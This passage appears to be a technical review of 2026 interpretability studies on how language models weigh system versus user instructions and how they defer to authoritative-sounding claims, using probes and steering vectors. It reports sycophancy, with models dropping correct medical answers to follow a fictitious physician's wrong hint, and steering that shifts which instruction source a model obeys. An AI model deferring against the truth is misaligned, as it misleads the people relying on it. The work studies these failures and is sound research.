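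Opposite signs are weak evidence that the model has detected anything. Instructions to write in French and to write in English would push a French word in opposite directions even if each acted on its own. The shares can also mislead. If *C*<sub>A</sub> is 1 and *C*<sub>B</sub> is −3, their sum is negative and the shares are −0.5 and 1.5, so the lower-ranked instruction gets the larger share for a token it pushed against. The first token often settles which language the answer is in, but it reveals little about whether the answer will run to ten sentences.

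### Steering with the difference between conflicts

Llama usually follows the majority and rarely the system message, so Zeng used a steering vector to try to make the model's activations on system–user conflicts more like those on majority conflicts. The vector was the average layer-12 MLP output on majority prompts minus the average on system–user prompts.

In one test, the model had to name the capital of China. The system message required fewer than five words, and the user asked for at least thirty. As Zeng increased the steering strength, the answers became shorter, as the system message required, and finally incoherent. But when Zeng swapped the two instructions, steering still shortened the answers, even though the system message now called for longer ones. In another test, the system message required the word "like" at least ten times, and the user asked for it less than twice. At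 strength 8, the model used the word 20 times. With the instructions swapped, so that the system message allowed it less than twice, the model used it 339 times, mostly by repeating one phrase.

Zeng concludes that the vector strengthens instruction following regardless of who gives the instruction. This small case study used a few prompts and reported no success rates. A random vector of the same length also shortened answers in the first version of the word-count test. Because the two instructions demanded opposite things, almost any large change to the answers would satisfy one of them. A vector that only made answers short or repetitive would therefore be hard to distinguish from one that made the model more obedient.

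The vector was also a poor test of whether the two kinds of conflict share a signal. It is the difference between activations on two kinds of prompt, so it captures everything that distinguishes them, including whether the system message contains an instruction. A better test would subtract activations on majority prompts where the majority lost from activations on those where it won, then add the result to the activations on system–user prompts.

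The follow-up paper *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (Zeng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used one technique to shift the outcomes of both kinds of conflict. When an attention head draws on a token, it copies a vector called the token's value. The researchers found the heads in which the lower-priority instruction contributed more to the first token than the higher-priority one. They then multiplied the values of the system message's instruction there by 3.5 and those of the user's instruction by 0.25. Llama-3.1-8B's obedience to the system message rose from 7–11% to 79–86%. The researchers also applied the technique in reverse to social cues, which cut obedience to the favoured source from 42–60% to 13–22%.

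Both kinds of instruction influence the answer through values that attention heads copy, as does nearly everything else in a prompt. The experimenter decides which instruction to strengthen, so the technique would work even in a model with no representation of authority. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether the heads they edited form a stable circuit for role priority.

### Eight models and 41 conflicts

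Balp-Straffon and colleagues studied only conflicts between system messages and users, but covered more of them. Their 41 pairs of conflicting requirements include JSON or plain English, formal or casual tone, and emojis or none. They tested each pair on 50 tasks, swapping which requirement was in the system message and which was in the user's, with five wordings for each message. Including controls, this made 114,800 prompts per model.

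All eight models met at least 94% of the requirements when nothing conflicted with them. In conflicts, the share of responses that followed the system message ranged from 0.10 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.96. To find out how much the system message itself contributed, the team also put both instructions in the user message and measured how often the first one won. Moving that instruction into the system message had three kinds of effect:

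- It helped in Gemma-4-31B (by 0.45), gpt-oss-20b (0.20) and Gemma-4-E4B (0.19).
- It made almost no difference in Gemma-3-27B and Gemma-4-E2B.
- It hurt in the two Llama models (by 0.29 and 0.26) and in Qwen2.5-7B (0.15).

The Gemma-3-27B result is simple to explain because the model's chat format has no separate system role and pastes the system message into the user's turn. The other differences are harder to attribute to role alone because an instruction's source determines its position, role and label at once, as Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava point out in *Position, Role or Label?* (2026).

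The effect of wording also depended on how the model already treated the system role. Adding a statement that the system message was locked and took absolute priority raised the rate at which gpt-oss-20b followed it by 0.27. That model already tended to follow the system message. The same statement barely changed the rate for Llama-3.1-8B, which did not.

### Can a probe predict the winner?

The team's probes beat predictions from prompt metadata by about as much in Qwen2.5-7B (0.95 against 0.75) and gpt-oss-20b (0.93 against 0.77) as in Llama-3.1-8B (0.97 against 0.80). The probes can therefore predict the outcome both in models that give little weight to the system message and in one that follows it.

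That doesn't make it a single signal for rank. In Qwen and gpt-oss, probes also did well at the last token of the system message, before the model had read anything from the user and so before there was a conflict to resolve. These probes presumably detect which requirement the system message contains, which helps predict the winner because some requirements win much more often than others. At later positions, their accuracy fell to 0.47–0.53, which is about chance.

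Probes also transferred poorly between requirements. If one direction encoded "the system message wins", a probe trained on, say, formatting conflicts should also predict the outcome of conflicts over tone. In Qwen, accuracy averaged 0.68 when probes were trained and tested on the same category of conflict and 0.50, which is chance, when the categories differed. In gpt-oss, the averages were 0.65 and 0.56. *Weight Patching* (2026) reports a related pattern for six instruction-following tasks, which share a general organisation but use partly task-specific components.

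These results are evidence against a single strong signal for role rank, even without considering social cues, though failed transfer doesn't rule out a shared component.

### Steering towards the system message

The causal test used four conflicts in Llama-3.1-8B: JSON or plain English, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". The team trained a logistic-regression probe on each conflict at layer 12, averaged the four probes' directions, and added the average to the model's activations. Counting only coherent responses, the share that followed the system message rose from 0.132 to 0.530.

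The average of the four probes did much better than other directions. At a steering strength of 5, it reached 0.395, while the individual probes reached only 0.11–0.26 and the direction that best separated the two outcomes reached 0.156. A probe trained on all the conflicts together was also weaker than the average, although the two directions had high cosine similarity.

The average's advantage might look like evidence of a shared core that the individual probes capture poorly. Suppose that the four probes have a cosine of ρ with one another and that the model responds in proportion to the push. Then, at equal strength, steering with the average has

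2 / √(1 + 3ρ)

times the mean effect of the individual probes. Averaging gains nothing if the probes are identical, and doubles the effect if they are perpendicular. In the experiment, the average raised compliance by 0.26, the best individual probe raised it by about 0.13, and the weakest had no positive effect. The responses weren't exactly proportional, but an advantage this large suggests that the four probes had little in common.

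The average could work for either of two reasons. Each conflict might have its own signal, and the average contains part of each. Or all four conflicts might depend on one signal that every probe estimates badly, and averaging cancels the errors. Testing the average on a fifth conflict would distinguish the two, because it should have no effect there if the signals are separate and should work about as well as before if there is only one. But Balp-Straffon's team tested the average only on the four conflicts that had supplied the probes, so their result doesn't show that it transfers to new conflicts.

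The results for individual conflicts are mixed. When the system message required plain English and the user wanted JSON, steering raised compliance with the system message to 0.85. With the instructions swapped, compliance stayed at its minimum. A direction that favours the system message should raise compliance in both cases, whereas one that favours plain English would raise it only in the first. The tense conflict was just as one-sided. But in the list-format and greeting conflicts, compliance exceeded 0.65 whichever instruction the system message gave, which a preference for one format or greeting can't explain. Those two conflicts are the best evidence in either study for a direction that tracks who gave an instruction.

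### How much does a near-zero cosine show?

Zeng's case for separate signals rests mainly on the near-zero cosines between the system–user probe and the social probes. But when Balp-Straffon's team used three methods to fit directions for a single task, the average cosines between those directions were also low, at 0.02–0.30. By Zeng's standard, that one task would have at least two separate signals.

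Two good directions for one task can be nearly perpendicular. Suppose an activation consists of two numbers. The first has a standard deviation of 10, and its average differs by 20 between the two outcomes. The second has a standard deviation of 0.1, and its average differs by 0.3. Difference of means gives the direction (20, 0.3), which predicts the outcome with 84% accuracy. A method that corrects for noise divides each difference by the variance. This gives the direction (0.2, 30), which has 96% accuracy. The cosine between the two directions is 0.02.

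Zeng used logistic regression for all four framings, so a disagreement between methods can't be the whole explanation. The social probes also resembled one another, which shows that the method can find similar directions for different framings. But the system–user probe had fewer examples of one outcome to learn from. Each framing had about 30,000 prompts, so if Llama followed the system message in 7% of them, the probe had only about 2,100 examples of that outcome, in a space of 4,096 dimensions. A probe for a social cue that won half the time would have had 15,000. Fewer examples make a probe noisier, which lowers its cosine similarity to the other probes. Fitting two system–user probes on separate halves of the prompts and comparing them would show how much of the gap is due to noise.

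The framings also differ in layout. All three social framings put both instructions in the user message and attach a source to each, while system–user conflicts split the instructions between two messages and name no source. The social probes might therefore resemble one another because their prompts do, rather than because Llama represents CEOs, scientific journals and majorities similarly. It would help to vary layout and source independently, for example by putting the intern's instruction in the system message and the CEO's in the user message, and then the reverse. Even then, a probe for role might detect more than role, since Laddha and colleagues review work that found such probes also respond to wording.

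Removing directions would be a stronger test than comparing their angles. An experimenter could fit one direction to the outcomes of system–user conflicts and another to the outcomes of CEO–intern conflicts, then remove each in turn and see whether each removal changes behaviour in both kinds of conflict. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (Kumar and Chopra, 2026) reports a similar experiment on factual claims, in which removing the direction for a "verified source" or for a user weakened mainly that cue's influence.

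## Does the direction for a claim's authority carry over to other subjects?

Conflicts between instructions concern authority over action. Authority over belief is simpler to test, because an experimenter can hold a claim fixed and change only how credible it sounds. If a model has one representation of how much to trust a claim, a direction fitted on claims about colours should also work on claims about what things are made of. Shih and colleagues tested this in September 2026. In Qwen2.5-7B, directions fitted on colours worked on new colour facts and on several other ways of making a claim sound credible. On claims about materials, the colour directions had only about 15% of the effect of directions fitted on materials.

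### One claim, stated as fact and as rumour

In the colour task, the model is given a false claim, such as that grass is purple, and then asked what colour grass is. It chooses among twelve colours, so it can answer from the prompt (purple) or from memory (green). The high-authority version of the claim is "The grass is definitely purple," and the low-authority version is "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple." Qwen followed high-authority claims 90% of the time and low-authority claims 14% of the time.

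The team found a direction for authority using other prompts, in which the claim was true. At each layer, the direction *d* is the difference between the means for the high-authority and low-authority versions of these prompts.

Using true claims is the best feature of the design. The model should output "green" for both versions of the prompt, so the difference between their activations mostly reflects how the prompt presents the claim. With false claims, the two versions often lead to different answers, so the difference would also include whatever makes the model output "purple" instead of "green".

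Steering with the resulting direction changes how often Qwen follows false claims. Adding 4*d* at layer 21 to the rumour prompts raised the rate from 14% to 76%, and subtracting 3*d* from the high-authority prompts cut it from 90% to 6%. In 76% of cases, the colour that gained most was the one in the claim, whichever colour that was, so the direction isn't just a push towards purple.

These pushes were three or four times as large as the average difference between the two kinds of prompt. For the interchange test, the team instead took each value from a matching prompt, so a rumour prompt received the value of its "definitely" counterpart and vice versa. They repeated each swap at every second layer from 10 to 24 and let the model recompute the layers in between.

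Gap closure, as before, is the sum of the two changes divided by the original gap. Let *p*<sub>high</sub> and *p*<sub>low</sub> be the rates at which the model follows the claim before any swap, *p*<sub>high←low</sub> the rate when high-authority prompts receive low-authority values, and *p*<sub>low←high</sub> the reverse. The definition then rearranges to

closure = 1 − (*p*<sub>high←low</sub> − *p*<sub>low←high</sub>) / (*p*<sub>high</sub> − *p*<sub>low</sub>)

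The fraction is the share of the gap that remains after the swaps. At a closure of 1, there is no gap between the two conditions, so authority no longer makes a difference. At a closure of 2, the gap is as large as it was before the swaps but runs in the opposite direction.

In one of the experiments on materials, the average probability of the claimed answer was 0.600 for high-authority prompts and 0.029 for low-authority ones, a gap of 0.571. After the swaps, the averages were 0.349 and 0.173, which left high-authority claims with an advantage of 0.176. Closure, the share of the original gap that the swaps removed, was therefore about 0.69.

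On colours, closure was 0.68 in Qwen, 0.56 in Llama-3.1-8B and 0.30 in OLMo-2-7B. Qwen's result is the most convincing because it beats its controls by the widest margin. Its authority direction had about 7 times the effect of the best covariance-matched control, which is a random mix of directions weighted towards those along which activations vary most. (The paper gives this margin as 18 in one place, but its figures of 0.35 and 0.049 imply about 7.) Llama's authority direction had only 1.2 times the effect of its best such control, and OLMo's was barely better than its control. The tests on subjects other than colour used only Qwen2.5-7B.

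Even a clean interchange result can be misleading. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that swapping values along a direction can activate a pathway that the unedited model doesn't use, although the swap is no larger than the natural difference.

### Other ways to sound credible

A direction fitted on "Definitely" and "unverified rumor" might track those two phrases rather than authority. Shih and colleagues therefore varied authority in five ways: wording, the credibility of the source, cited evidence, consensus and the speaker's confidence. They fitted a direction for each and used it to steer the model on the other four, still asking only about colours.

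In both Qwen and Llama, the directions for wording, source credibility, evidence and consensus all worked on one another's prompts, with much larger effects than a random direction. This is evidence that they share some representation, since prompts that cite a study have little vocabulary in common with prompts that cite a widespread opinion.

Confidence was the exception. Replacing "I might be wrong" with "I am certain" changed how often Qwen followed the claim by only about one percentage point, and the direction fitted on that contrast had little steering effect anywhere. The other four directions could still change Qwen's answers on confidence prompts, so those prompts could be steered, but the answers depended little on how sure the speaker claimed to be.

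*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Kümpel et al., 2026), a behavioural study, reports similar results about which cues matter. It compared how often 16 models accepted false claims phrased in 19 ways. Appeals to authority were significantly more persuasive than average, while tentative claims ("might be") and reports of someone else's belief ("my brother believes") were significantly less persuasive. Emphatic claims, including ones with "definitely", did not differ significantly from average. If that holds for Qwen2.5-7B, the difference between the two versions of the grass example may come mostly from "unverified rumor", and the direction may track reasons to *distrust* a claim more than reasons to trust it. Comparing both versions with a plain "The grass is purple" would help test this.

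The cue tests also used steering at three times the natural difference, which is a lenient test. The tests on new subjects used interchange, so part of the contrast between the two sets of results comes from the method.

### From colours to materials

Directions fitted on some colour facts also work on other colour facts. In a separate experiment, the team fitted directions on 36 subjects, such as grass, and tested them on 24 others. Closure was 0.65, close to the 0.68 in the main experiment.

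They then built a second task with the same prompt structure but questions about what objects are made of. It had 132 objects and twelve possible materials, none of which was an answer in the colour task. Without a misleading claim, Qwen gave the right material 98.8% of the time. With one, it followed high-authority claims 56 percentage points more often than low-authority ones, so authority affected its answers here too. The team fitted material directions on 48 objects and tested them on the other 84.

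| Gap closure | Tested on colours | Tested on materials |
|---|---|---|
| Directions fitted on colours | 0.736 | 0.085 |
| Directions fitted on materials | 0.214 | 0.574 |

In every cell, the swapped values came from the task under test, and only the direction changed. (The 0.736 and the 0.68 above come from separate runs.) A direction taken from the other subject kept 15% of the native effect on materials and 29% on colours. The colour directions scored 0.085 on materials, which isn't clearly a real effect because the best of eight control directions scored 0.043. The material directions beat their controls on colours by 0.199.

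The team acknowledges that the comparison is flawed because they tested the colour directions on the same 36 subjects they had used for fitting, but tested the material directions on new objects. That could inflate the native colour score, though probably not by much, given the score of 0.65 on unseen subjects. The two tasks also used different sets of prompts for fitting, so we can't attribute the drop to the change of subject alone.

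If a claim's authority had a single linear representation, the two rows of the table would be the same, but they differ greatly. Still, the result is weaker evidence against a shared core than it looks. In the simple model used earlier, interchange along a borrowed direction keeps a share of the native effect equal to the *square* of the cosine between the two directions. Keeping 15% of the effect therefore implies a cosine of about 0.38, and keeping 29% implies about 0.54. Those cosines would correspond to a shared core with 62–73% of each direction's length.

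But the model is crude. It predicts that borrowing keeps the same share of the effect both ways, since a cosine is symmetric, but the measured shares differ by a factor of about two. If general disruption accounts for part of the 0.085, the lower figure is also too high. Still, with a cosine of 0.38, steering materials with the colour direction at three times its natural strength would move activations along the material direction by about 3 × 0.38 ≈ 1.1 times the natural difference, if the two differences are similar in size. A steering test like the one for cues might then have shown that authority carries over from colours to materials, even though interchange showed that it mostly doesn't in the same language model.

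### More dimensions

A single direction per layer might capture too little of the representation, so the team added more, taken from the differences between high- and low-authority versions of *false* claims. On the 24 unseen colour subjects, closure rose from 0.65 with one direction to 1.38 with two and 1.67 with four.

The added directions were not specific to authority. Pairs fitted to shuffled labels always matched or beat the real pair, and sets of four fitted the same way matched or beat the real set in 66 of 99 attempts. Keeping the original authority direction and replacing the second with a random mixture from the same small set of directions also tended to work better than the real pair. This is likely because activations on false claims also contain the model's emerging choice between the claim and its memory. Copying enough of those activations from one prompt to another would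 copy that choice, whatever led to it. These gains therefore don't show that authority occupies several dimensions, or that a larger subspace for authority would transfer better to materials.

### Moving the value instead of the direction

The material test reused a direction from the colour task but took its values from material prompts. The team also did the opposite, taking only the values from the colour task and using a direction fitted on materials. Suppose that on colour prompts, positions along the colour direction average 9 for confident claims and 3 for rumours. An experimenter can take the 9 from a confident claim about grass and insert it into a rumour about a spoon, along the material direction.

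The colour and material scales might differ, so the team fitted a slope *a* and an offset *b* at each layer to convert one into the other. With *u* as the unit direction for materials and *z*<sub>colour</sub> as the colour prompt's position along the colour direction, the edit was

*h*′ = *h* + (*a z*<sub>colour</sub> + *b* − *u · h*) *u*

This closed 0.684 of the gap on materials. (The worked example above gives 0.69 for the same experiment because it uses probabilities, whereas 0.684 is based on how often the claimed answer came first.) The variations are more informative than the 0.684 figure.

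| Value inserted along the material directions | Gap closure |
|---|---|
| From an individual colour prompt, converted | 0.684 |
| From an individual colour prompt, unconverted | 0.763 |
| Average for colour prompts, converted | 0.702 |
| Average for material prompts | 0.766 |
| From a colour prompt, with the authority assignment broken | 0.077 |

The last row is the control, and it shows that the model responds to whether the value came from a high- or a low-authority prompt. It differs from the first row by 0.606, with a 95% interval of 0.468–0.798.

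In the other rows, an average does as well as the value from any particular prompt, so individual values seem to add nothing beyond "high" or "low". An experimenter could get the same result by choosing one suitable number for each condition, without looking at a colour prompt. A value from the same object and claim gave no advantage either, since all four successful versions scored higher than ordinary interchange between matching material prompts (0.574). These results therefore don't establish that the colour and material tasks have a common scale of authority, with a separate direction for each task.

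Unconverted values work, which shows that "high" on the colour scale is close enough to "high" on the material scale to have the right effect. The two scales may reflect a common quantity, or the two kinds of prompt may only produce activations of similar size and spread.

Numbers allow a stricter version of this test, because a model has to get the exact value right. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied sums that a model read either as text or from an image. Reusing the text subspace on images, or the reverse, recovered 53% of the effect on the model's answers. Fitting a rotation and a rescaling raised recovery to 91%. Inserting an average could not have produced that result, since each swap had to yield one particular number. An equivalent test for authority would need many grades of credibility, from gossip to a reference work, and a check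 that each grade in one task produces the matching degree of trust in the other.

Shih and colleagues also selected the comparisons in the table from 113 measurements and 52 paired contrasts after they knew the original closure result, and they did not adjust the intervals for this. The selection casts little doubt on the difference between 0.684 and 0.077, but it is a good reason to ignore the ranking of the four successful versions, whose intervals overlap heavily anyway.

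The team write that a common representation is still possible. They say weak transfer might come from differences in prompts, in scale or in the geometry of the activations. They add that it doesn't rule out a shared *nonlinear* representation with linear directions specific to each task. Binding by multiplication would be one example. If Qwen combined the same "trustworthy" vector with a colour slot in one task and a material slot in the other, each task would have its own direction, but a value could still mean the same thing in both. The value transfer is compatible with this but doesn't require it.

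### Readable in another subject, but not used

The third pair of subjects was facts about states and facts about countries. An authority direction fitted on either subject distinguished high- from low-authority claims about the other almost perfectly, with an AUROC of at least 0.995. But swapping values along the direction fitted on the other subject barely changed the model's choices. The largest effect of a swap at any of the 28 layers was 0.014 for countries and 0.038 for states, whereas authority itself shifted choices by 0.454 for countries and 0.492 for states.

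An AUROC near 1 is weak evidence of a common direction, for the reasons given earlier, and the near-zero effects are weak evidence against one. The team edited one layer at a time here, whereas the colour and material swaps covered eight layers, and they note that single-layer swaps had smaller effects on colours too. They tabulate effects only for directions borrowed from another task. Without the effect of a single-layer swap along each task's own direction, it's hard to know how much of the failure comes from borrowing.

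The same experiment also tested a simpler change, adding redundant sentences to the prompts, such as a statement that each place is itself. This left the facts and the claims unchanged, but the effect of authority on the model's choices fell from 0.454 to 0.120 for countries and from 0.492 to 0.065 for states. Irrelevant padding had a similar effect. In both cases, the claims' authority could be read from the activations just as well as before. So Qwen's activations can distinguish a rumour from a firm statement even when the distinction barely affects the answer, and a probe alone would not detect the change.

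Probes can also work across subjects in models other than Qwen2.5-7B and on claims other than simple facts. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave two 32-billion-parameter models, Qwen and OLMo, group conversations in which four sources disagreed over an estimate. They varied whether one source described a sensible method or used technical jargon from the wrong field. They fitted a difference-of-means probe for this contrast on one of three subjects (customer retention, advertising returns and disease prevalence) and tested it on the others. Its average AUROC was 0.83 in Qwen and 0.92 in OLMo. A probe for whether the reported statistics were mathematically possible scored only 0.52 and 0.56.

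The models' estimates followed the same pattern. A sensible-sounding method made a source much more influential, and impossible statistics added about 74% as much influence as valid ones. The property that carries over between subjects in these models is therefore closer to *sounding* like an expert than to being right. In their causal tracing, Pradhan and Goley corrupted the words that described the source's method. This tests whether those words matter, but not whether the model uses the probe's direction in every subject.

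### Is there a more general switch between prompt and memory?

Other researchers have found directions that do carry over between subjects, but these represent whether the model answers from the prompt or from memory, whatever the reason, rather than a claim's authority.

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026) computed a direction by taking the average activation on questions asked alone and subtracting the average on the same questions preceded by a false passage. Adding this direction should favour answers from memory, and subtracting it the passage. They fitted it on one set of questions and tested it on four others without refitting. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the rate of answers from memory from 15.8% to 83.9% on one set, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on another. In Gemma-2-9B, the rate on that second set rose from 48.0% to 76.8%. Directions fitted on a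 single relation, such as a person's religion, also worked on others, such as a product's manufacturer, which is about as large a change of subject as going from colours to materials.

Two features of the design limit what we can conclude about authority. First, the direction separates prompts that contain a passage from prompts that don't, so the source's standing never varies. Much of the direction's effect doesn't depend on a conflict between the passage and the model's memory. On the set where Llama's answers from memory rose most, the original direction raised them to 86.5%, but a direction made with irrelevant passages still raised them to 74.0%, and one made with passages that agreed with the model's memory raised them to 72.6%. Second, Lou's team chose the steering strength on a validation set, and for Llama it was often between 1.4 and 3 times the average difference. The colour direction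 might have looked more general if its strength had been chosen the same way.

Lou and colleagues also report better results on retrieved documents, long conversations and instruction following, which would extend their findings to authority over action. However, their examples of improvement used positive steering strengths, which they define as favouring memory over the prompt. Until someone explains why that would help a model follow a document or an instruction, the controlled factual tests are more reliable evidence.

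In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It*, Minder, Du and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3.1-8B on prompts that told it either to ignore a passage or to rely on it alone. They then searched for a single direction along which swapping values would reverse the choice. With the instruction removed, setting the value along that direction got the model to give both the answer from memory and the passage's answer for 83% of questions. The direction also worked in the version of Llama without this training, at 73%, and on question sets that required an extra step of reasoning or some arithmetic. But the training prompts stated which source to use, and a model could have a general way to follow such instructions without having a general way to judge which source to trust.

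In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) averaged over 27 kinds of fact and got a direction that also worked on two other question sets, in models with 1 to 2 billion parameters. Making the models copy from the prompt took a push of 3 times the average difference. Making them answer from memory again took 30 times, and caused large spikes in a standard measure of how unnatural the text is. The effect of such a large push is weak evidence of how the models behave without one.

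A switch of this kind doesn't always carry over, either. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?* (2026) compared prompts that presented information as stored memory with prompts that gave it directly. The directions for the two kinds of prompt had cosine similarities of 0.736 and 0.548, but steering the direct prompts with the stored-memory direction moved answers the wrong way.

These results and the colour–material result could both be true. Qwen might have a fairly general mechanism for choosing between prompt and memory, but represent the judgments of authority that this mechanism uses in partly subject-specific ways. An experimenter could test this by fitting a prompt-or-memory direction on many subjects, then using interchange to swap values along it between the "definitely" and "rumor" versions of claims about materials. If authority acts through a general mechanism, the swap should close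 much more of the gap than the 0.085 that the colour direction closed.

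## Is an expert's standing represented apart from the question being answered?

The colour and material experiments varied how a claim sounded. A more direct way to study an expert's standing is to keep the claim's wording fixed and change only the rank of the person said to believe it. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) did this with medical exam questions in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*. They found that models deferred more to higher ranks but that no averaged vector reproduced the effect, and concluded that there is no general "trust more" direction. Their experiment can't support that conclusion, because the vectors also carried the suggested answer, which averaging would cancel.

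### The same wrong answer from four ranks

The questions came from a US medical licensing exam and had four options each. A hint after the options attributed a wrong answer to a person of a certain rank, as in "thinks the answer is B". The rank was first-year medical student, third-year student, chief resident or board-certified physician, and the wrong answer to a given question was the same for all four.

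On questions the models had answered correctly without a hint, the physician's hint cut accuracy to 15% in Llama-3.1-8B, 29% in Qwen3-8B and 34% in Gemma-2-9B. (The paper compares these figures with a baseline of about 60%, which presumably refers to the whole exam, since the baseline for these questions is 100% by definition.) Hints from lower ranks had less effect. Gemma abandoned its correct answer on 291 questions after the resident's hint, 117 after the third-year student's and 68 after the first-year student's.

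*Who Endorsed It?* (Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam, 2026), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers, found this pattern more widely, testing 11 models on mathematics, law and medicine. On the medical licensing questions, a wrong hint from a first-year student lowered one DeepSeek model's accuracy by 2 points, and the same hint from a physician lowered it by 36. Comparing ranks is safer here than comparing scores with and without a hint, because Qwen-2.5-14B scored 18 points higher with a first-year student's wrong suggestion than with no hint. Something other than medical knowledge, perhaps the prompt format, must have held down its original score.

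### What averaging removes

To look for a general authority signal, Joswin and colleagues took the last token's activation at one layer and subtracted the activation for the same question without a hint:

*v*<sub>q</sub> = *h*<sub>q</sub>(physician) − *h*<sub>q</sub>(no hint)

They then added *v*<sub>q</sub> to the prompt without a hint. This reproduced 63–82% of the answer changes the physician had caused. The average of all these vectors reproduced at most 7%, no better than a random vector. They also subtracted the first-year student's activation from the physician's and added the result to prompts with a hint from a student or resident. Again, this worked only with vectors from individual questions, not with their average.

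The success of the individual vectors is weak evidence about how the model represents authority. The team used the logit lens, which decodes an intermediate activation as if it were the model's final one, to find the first layer from which the hinted letter stayed ahead of the correct one. At that layer, the activation already contains something like "answer B, not C", and *v*<sub>q</sub> carries that to the other prompt. The difference between the physician and student activations carries it too, since the model often follows one and not the other.

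To see what happens to the average, suppose that each vector is the sum of a common authority part and a part for the letters:

*v*<sub>q</sub> = *c* + *ℓ*<sub>hinted</sub> − *ℓ*<sub>correct</sub>

If every letter is hinted as often as it is correct, the letter parts cancel and the average is *c*. For example, with two options and two numbers per activation, a hint from A to B might give (1, 2) and a hint from B to A might give (1, −2). Their average is (1, 0), which keeps the authority part and favours neither answer. No fixed vector could have done well on this test, because even one that made the model answer B every time would match the hint on only about a quarter of the questions.

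This explanation works only if the hinted letter varies between questions. The paper doesn't describe how the team chose the letter, but the hinted letters in its four example prompts are B, C, D and D.

The prompts that received the average hint vector also contained no hint, so if *c* means "trust this source", there was no source to trust. The physician–student vector avoids this problem, but the team added it at a layer where the model had already selected the physician's answer. A signal for trust might act earlier, by affecting how much of the hint the model copies to the last token. The team also report no results for larger multiples of the average vector, whereas the colour direction of Shih and colleagues had a large steering effect at four times the natural difference, on prompts that contained the claim.

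Cancellation can't be the whole story, though. The paper's appendix gives the average shift for each rank. In Gemma, the physician's has length 61.2, the first-year student's has length 41–45, and their cosine is 0.57. The difference between them therefore has a length of about

√(61² + 43² − 2 × 61 × 43 × 0.57) ≈ 51

A large average difference between the ranks remains, and adding such a difference at this layer barely affects the answer. The appendix concludes that authority has a "dedicated representational subspace", which is hard to reconcile with the main text. A better test would average only over questions with the same correct and hinted letters, or avoid using letters.

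### Averages that do change answers

Kumar and Chopra had models answer trivia questions in their own words instead of with letters. Their authority vector averages the shifts caused by a "verified source" endorsing the right answer and a wrong one, which by design cancels much of the answer content. Adding the vector to prompts with no endorsement made four of five models abandon a correct answer on 16–59% of questions at the best setting, while a vector fitted to shuffled labels had no effect. Removing the authority vector from prompts with a wrong endorsement reduced agreement with that endorsement from 42.7% to 5.2% in Qwen3.5-27B and by 16–30 percentage points in three other models. The vector also worked without refitting on questions about everyday physical reasoning. It had no reliable effect in the fifth model, Gemma-4-26B.

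This is good evidence that an averaged direction can influence deference across questions. But the vector comes from comparing an endorsement with no endorsement, so it may represent the presence of a recommendation more than the recommender's standing.

The direction used by Mammen and colleagues is closer to standing. They wrote correct answers to open questions in the style of a professor and in the style of a high-school student, without mentioning either, and took the difference of means. When a wrong hint was attributed to a physician, subtracting this vector in the middle layers moved accuracy back towards its level without a hint. Adding it made low-ranked sources more persuasive. If this holds up, *sounding* like an expert and being *called* one share a representation, and the later paper was wrong to rule out simple vector-based remedies. However, the team compared the result only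 with accuracy without a hint. They did not compare it with the effect of a random vector, so any sufficiently disruptive change to the activations might have weakened the hint.

*Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues, 2026) illustrates that disruption is a real possibility. It paired each question with all three wrong letters and used an averaged vector to cut agreement with a fictitious expert from 96% to 25%, which is the rate guessing would produce. A model that ignored the expert and answered 60% of questions correctly would agree only 13% of the time, because its errors would be spread over three wrong letters. In four of the five models, the best result was within one point of 25%. The formula also *adds* the contribution of the tokens that had led the model to defer, which should increase deference. The result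 therefore can't show that averaging isolated an authority signal.

### Was the correct answer erased?

Joswin and colleagues also claim that a physician's hint erases the correct answer from the model's representations. They trained probes on prompts without hints to read the correct letter from the last token, then applied them to prompts with hints. On questions where the physician changed Gemma's answer, the probes' accuracy fell from above 0.9 to about 0.05. A nonlinear probe failed too, which they take as proof that the model hadn't just moved the information elsewhere.

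The training prompts can't support that inference. When a model answers correctly, the correct letter is also the one it is about to output, so a probe can succeed by reading either. A wrong hint can make the two differ. A probe that reads the upcoming output will then score near zero where the model followed the hint and near 100% where it still answered correctly, which is what the team found. A nonlinear probe trained on the same prompts has no better basis for picking the correct letter over the upcoming one.

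Testing for erasure would require training a new probe on prompts with hints and testing it on new questions. Its accuracy would need to exceed 33%, not 25%, because a probe that detected only the hint could rule out one wrong letter and guess among the other three.

The hint also can't erase anything the model has worked out at the question and option tokens, because it comes after them in the prompt. In these models, each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the activations at the question and option tokens are identical with and without the hint. The hint can only change how much of that information reaches the last token, or what competes with it there.

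In some cases, written reasoning also suggests that models retain the correct answer when they defer. In one of the team's examples, Gemma correctly reasons that a patient with untreated diabetes has low bicarbonate, then chooses the physician's option, which lists it as high. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes reasoning that reaches the correct answer, often over hundreds of tokens, before explicitly deferring to a hint. *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026) hypothesises that models suppress the correct answer when they defer, which fits these cases better than the idea that the answer is erased. But a hint can also change the reasoning. Under a physician's hint, Qwen attributed a baby's caramel-like odour to the wrong metabolic disease, which made the suggested treatment seem right.

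### "I am an expert" and "an expert thinks"

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, found that a user's stated expertise hardly affects how often models agree with the user's wrong opinion. They put such opinions before general-knowledge questions and tested seven models with about 7 billion parameters. When the user said only "I believe the right answer is B", the models agreed 64% of the time on average. Introducing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an advanced expert barely changed this rate, and the team concluded that models do not represent a user's expertise.

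They also tested the same introductions in the third person, such as "An expert in abstract algebra has a deep and broad understanding of the field". The table shows how often the four instruction-tuned models agreed with the wrong answer.

| Model | "I", beginner | "I", advanced | "They", beginner | "They", advanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.7% | 45.8% | 23.9% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.0% | 39.5% | 23.5% | 34.1% |
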